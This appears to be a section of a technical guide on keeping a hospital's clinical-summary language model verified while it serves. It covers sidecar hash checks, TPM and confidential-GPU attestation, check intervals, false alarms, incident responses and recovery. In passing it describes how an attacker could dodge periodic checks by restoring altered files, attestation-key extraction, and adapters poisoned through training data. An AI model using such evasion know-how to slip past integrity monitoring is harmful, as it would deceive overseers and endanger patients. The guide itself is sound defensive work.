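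### Running the verifier beside the server

When Sigstore announced its model validation operator, the operator checked models only at start-up. Kliukovkin mentions a prototype of a continuous mode that runs the verifier as a sidecar, a container that runs alongside the server for the life of the pod.

Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* explains that a sidecar's readiness probe helps determine whether the whole pod is ready. A sidecar that finds a mismatch can therefore log it and fail the probe. Kubernetes then removes the pod's address from the list that it uses to distribute requests, while the server container keeps running. This has several limits:

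- The server can finish requests that it has already received, and connections that are already open may carry new ones.
- If the server collects notes from a queue instead of waiting for requests, it will carry on collecting them.
- The pod keeps its passwords and network access, so an intruder can still use it to copy patients' notes.
- If the attacker restores the original file, the next check passes and the pod may return to service. The verifier should therefore stay in the failed state until a person clears it.
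- Kubernetes doesn't replace a pod just because it isn't ready, so the service loses capacity.

A sidecar doesn't automatically replace the start-up check either. Unless the sidecar has a startup probe, Kubernetes starts the next container as soon as the sidecar's process is running, possibly before the sidecar has hashed anything. The hospital should keep the init container or give the sidecar a startup probe that succeeds only after the first full check.

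Because the continuous mode is a prototype, the hospital should test how its own version behaves. It can change one byte in a test pod's model and see whether the log records the mismatch, requests stop and the server still runs.

### Remote attestation of the serving machine

An intruder who controls the operating system can give the verifier false results. Remote attestation provides evidence that doesn't depend entirely on what the operating system reports.

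On an ordinary server, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record the digest of a file when a program opens it. A trusted platform module (TPM) signs evidence of those records. Keylime, an open-source tool, collects the evidence and compares it with the digests the hospital allows. According to *TPM-Attest* (2026), a repeat check with Keylime takes less than three seconds. The hospital could run one every few minutes, but Keylime doesn't inspect memory.

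The hospital also has to choose which files IMA records. The policy in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) covered every program that ran and every file the administrator account read. If the hospital's server read the weights under an ordinary account, IMA wouldn't record them under this policy. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms in Keylime, and describes five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. Automatically generated policies reduced these problems.

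Some processors and GPUs can also protect the weights from the machine's administrator. Intel TDX and an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode together protect them in the processor's memory, on the connection to the GPU and in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the evidence a customer receives, which is a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate report from the GPU.

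Hardware protection slows inference moderately. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models on protected processors and found that throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. On NVIDIA's H100 GPU, throughput fell by 4% to 8%, and the drop shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the newer H200. These averages may understate the slowdown under heavy load. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

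The evidence still has gaps:

- **Changes after launch.** The main measurements date from when the machine started. A new quote may therefore look normal after an intruder has hijacked the running program. *WarpGuard* (2026) cites an attack on running GPU code that load-time attestation could not detect.
- **Connections between GPUs.** On NVIDIA's B300 systems, the host's software manages the network that joins the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers could not yet include that software or its routing tables in the evidence. This doesn't affect the hospital's model, which fits on one GPU.
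- **Physical access.** In the TEE.fail attack, researchers placed a device between a processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that they could extract attestation keys and use them to run AI workloads without protection while appearing to have it. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD don't plan to issue fixes.

Remote attestation therefore works best against an intruder who comes in over the network. If the hospital rents its machines, it still has to trust the provider to control who can open them.

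### Rechecking approvals while the model serves

If the quality team withdraws its approval of an adapter, file integrity checks and machine attestation will still pass, so someone has to re-evaluate the signed claims and find the running pods that depend on the withdrawn approval.

Google Cloud has a service that does this for container images. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* explains that it reviews the images of running pods at least every 24 hours and logs any that no longer meet the customer's policy. It can detect an attestation that is no longer valid or a newly discovered vulnerability. It also reports pods that staff deployed under an emergency exception, which would help the hospital keep track of them. It doesn't stop any pods. Google Cloud's *Use the simple signing attestation check* describes the service as a preview.

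The policy for running pods is separate from the one that controls deployment. If the hospital tightened only the deployment policy, the service would keep checking running pods against the old rules. The service also checks only container images, so it would miss a model that a pod had downloaded from a storage bucket.

A 24-hour interval is too long for the summariser. After the quality team withdrew a dangerous adapter, clinicians could receive its summaries for another day, or longer if nobody read the log. The hospital's own list of withdrawals is a small file, so each replica's verifier can fetch it every five minutes with almost no overhead.

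### How often to hash 14 GB

Checking the model's files more often shortens the time that a change can go unnoticed, but the verifier has to read 14 GB each time. In Kliukovkin's tests, the disk delivered about 118 MB per second when the files were too large to stay in memory. At that speed, one check of the hospital's model takes:

h = 14,000 MB ÷ 118 MB/s ≈ 119 seconds

Suppose that checks start every T seconds and report their results at the end. In the worst case, someone alters a part of a file just after the verifier has read it. The verifier reads that part again T seconds later and raises the alarm when the check ends, so:

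longest delay ≈ T + h

average read load = 14 GB ÷ T

| Interval | Longest delay | Average read load | Share of disk time | Data read per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 47 MB/s | 40% | 4,032 GB |
| 15 minutes | 17 minutes | 16 MB/s | 13% | 1,344 GB |
| 1 hour | 62 minutes | 3.9 MB/s | 3.3% | 336 GB |
| 6 hours | 6 hours 2 minutes | 0.6 MB/s | 0.6% | 56 GB |
| 24 hours | 24 hours 2 minutes | 0.2 MB/s | 0.1% | 14 GB |

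An hourly check is reasonable here because checking every five minutes would take up 40% of the disk's time, and the altered file does no harm until a server loads it. If the start command also hashes the files, a server can't load the altered copy simply by restarting. The hourly check then mainly alerts the hospital that someone has been changing its files.

If the operating system still has the files in memory, the check takes about 13 seconds and hardly uses the disk. But it is then reading the copy in memory, which could differ from the files on a network drive if another machine has changed them.

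Replicas that share network storage also share its read bandwidth. A hundred replicas that each read 14 GB every hour would create an average load of 389 MB per second, more than three times what Kliukovkin's disk could deliver. It would be better for one verifier to check the shared files for all of them.

Periodic checks often miss brief changes. If an attacker alters a file for three minutes and then restores it, an hourly check has about a 5% chance of catching the change. Checking at random times doesn't improve this average, but it prevents the attacker from choosing a moment when no check is due. Hashing the weights in GPU memory is a better defence, because the altered weights remain there after the file is restored.

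### False alarms across many replicas

A digest comparison doesn't produce mismatches by chance, but the system around it can fail. A disk may respond too slowly, a volume may be missing, or an engineer may correct a template without updating the manifest. The number of false alarms to expect is:

false alarms per day = replicas × checks per day × false-alarm rate

Suppose the hospital has 20 replicas, checks each one hourly and gets a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. It would run 480 checks a day and get an average of 0.48 false alarms a day, or about 175 a year. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day would be 38%. If the hospital checked every five minutes, it would get nearly six false alarms a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

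The verifier should report "could not finish" separately from "digest mismatch", and repeat a failed check before anyone acts on it. If the two results are independent, both will be false alarms only once in a million checks, or once in a little under six years at 480 checks a day. The hospital should expect less protection than this, because the same cause often affects both checks.

If an update job changes the tokenizer on all 20 replicas, every check will fail, even when repeated. Automatically removing each replica that fails would take down the whole service. The hospital could let the system remove up to a quarter of the replicas automatically, then call the on-call engineer and the clinical lead. If they don't decide within ten minutes, the service falls back to showing clinicians the full notes. If only the files on disk have changed, the other replicas are probably safe for those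 ten minutes because they loaded their weights earlier. If the weights in GPU memory have changed, the system shouldn't wait.

### Six responses, from an alert to a shutdown

| Response | What triggers it at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Alert | A recheck can't finish, or an approval has expired within its seven-day allowance |
| Stop new traffic | A repeated check confirms a changed file on one replica, or three rechecks in a row can't finish |
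| Isolate | The weights in memory have changed, or the server has loaded an unknown adapter |
| Withdraw credentials | Attestation fails without an innocent explanation, or an intruder may have used the pod |
| Return to the last verified version | Several replicas have the same fault, or the quality team withdraws its approval |
| Shut down | No version passes every check, or the hospital can no longer trust its verifier |

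The table lists responses from mildest to most severe, but staff don't have to try them in order. If an intruder is copying patients' notes, the hospital should immediately isolate the pod and withdraw its credentials.

A recheck that can't finish gets a milder response than a start-up check that can't, because the running replica has already passed once. Without the limit of three attempts, an attacker could keep the verifier from completing a check indefinitely.

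Staff can isolate a pod by blocking its network connections and removing the label that ties it to the service. Kubernetes then starts a replacement, and the original stays available for examination. The replacement must pass the start-up check, so it won't serve altered files from the same storage.

The pod's credentials include its database password and its keys for the hosted model and the drug-interaction tool. Each replica needs its own credentials, because revoking shared ones would also cut off healthy replicas. Hardware evidence can trigger revocation automatically. In the 2019 bare-metal system, Keylime could detect a violation in under a second and then revoke the keys for network and disk encryption, which effectively isolated the server. The hospital could get a similar result by issuing credentials that last 15 minutes and renewing them only after a fresh attestation.

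A rollback can restore a version that is not the last verified one. If adapter 4 fails, for example, a standard rollback might restore adapter 3, which the hospital has already withdrawn. Rollbacks should therefore be checked against the same policy as new releases.

When staff shut down a server, they should confirm that its process has stopped. Kubernetes warns that a pod may keep running after a forced deletion has removed it from the cluster's records.

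### Keeping evidence

Deleting a pod also destroys its temporary volume, which may hold the only copy of the altered file. Restarting a container clears the weights from GPU memory. Before doing either, staff should save:

- the altered files and their digests
- the manifest, approvals and withdrawal list that the verifier used
- the verifier's results, including the last successful check
- the pod's specification, its logs and the server's list of adapters
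- the digests of the weights in GPU memory, and a copy of the weights if possible
- network logs and records of who had access to the pod

Staff should store the evidence on a system that the pod's administrators can't edit, and record who collected each item and when. The logs may contain patients' notes, so they need the same protection as the notes. If the pod is still sending data to an intruder, staff should cut its connections before collecting evidence.

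### Summaries that clinicians have already read

The hospital has to decide which earlier summaries to distrust. Suppose replica 2 passed a check of its GPU memory at 9:00, failed the next at 10:00 and stopped receiving requests at 10:02. Every summary it wrote between 9:00 and 10:02 is suspect, or about 41 summaries at a rate of 40 an hour. To find them, the hospital needs a record of which replica and release produced each summary.

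The period can be much longer. If the hospital had never hashed the weights in GPU memory, it would have to go back to when the server loaded them. If it withdrew an adapter because of poisoned training data, every summary it had ever generated with that adapter would be suspect.

Staff should mark the affected summaries in patients' records and tell the clinicians who read them. They shouldn't delete the summaries, because a clinician may have based a decision on one and the hospital will need to know what it contained. A verified release can write new summaries, but someone should first read the full notes of patients who received a new drug, had surgery or went home during that period.

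### What to show before service resumes

A matching digest isn't enough to bring the service back, since the files also matched before the incident. The hospital could require the following:

1. Staff know how the change happened and have closed that route. If they can't find the cause, they move the service to a different machine and check it more often.
2. The machine has passed a fresh attestation, or staff have rebuilt it from a trusted image.
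3. The model comes from the separate copy of the approved release, and its digests, signatures and approvals all pass.
4. Staff have replaced every credential that the affected pod could read.
5. The verifier detects a planted change of one byte.
6. The model gives acceptable summaries of a fixed set of test notes, including notes that mention allergies and negations.
7. Someone who didn't carry out the repair approves the return.

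The service can then restart with one replica, while clinicians compare its summaries with the full notes.

### When shutting down does more harm

Suppose an operating system update at 2 a.m. makes attestation fail on every machine. The weights match on disk and in GPU memory, and all the approvals are current. If the policy shuts the service down automatically, three doctors in the emergency department lose the summaries for 60 patients. Reading the full notes instead would take them ten extra minutes per patient, or ten hours in total. Some patients would wait longer for treatment, and a tired doctor could miss an allergy in a long set of notes.

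A restricted service would probably do less harm. The hospital could block all outside connections, including those to the hosted model and the drug-interaction tool, and show the original passages beside each summary. Doctors would read the full notes only for the patients at greatest risk. The on-call engineer would have until 6 a.m. to confirm the cause, after which the service would stop.

An intruder who controlled the operating system could forge the matching digests, so they don't justify this choice by themselves. The engineer also needs separate evidence that the update caused the failures, such as a log on another system showing that every machine installed it minutes earlier. If the weights had changed, the hospital should stop the summaries despite the extra work, because doctors know when a summary is missing but may not notice when one leaves out an allergy.

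### Practising the response

Published tests of these responses seem to be rare, and those above mostly measure detection. The hospital can learn more from its own exercises, run in a test cluster with invented patients:

| Exercise | What the hospital should find out |
|---|---|
| Change one byte in one replica's weights file | Whether the alarm comes within 62 minutes, and how long staff take to respond |
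| Change the file, restart the server, then restore the file | Whether the start command blocks the altered weights |
| Load an unapproved adapter | Whether staff can list every summary that it affected |
| Change a template on all replicas at once | Whether the limit on automatic removals works |
| Withdraw the current adapter's approval | Whether the rollback refuses adapter 3 |
| Make attestation fail at night | Whether the on-call staff can reach someone with authority to restrict the service |

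Staff should record when each step happened, from the planted change to the approved return. If the alarm takes two minutes but finding the affected summaries takes two days, checking the files more often won't help much. In that case, the hospital should first improve its records of which replica wrote each summary.
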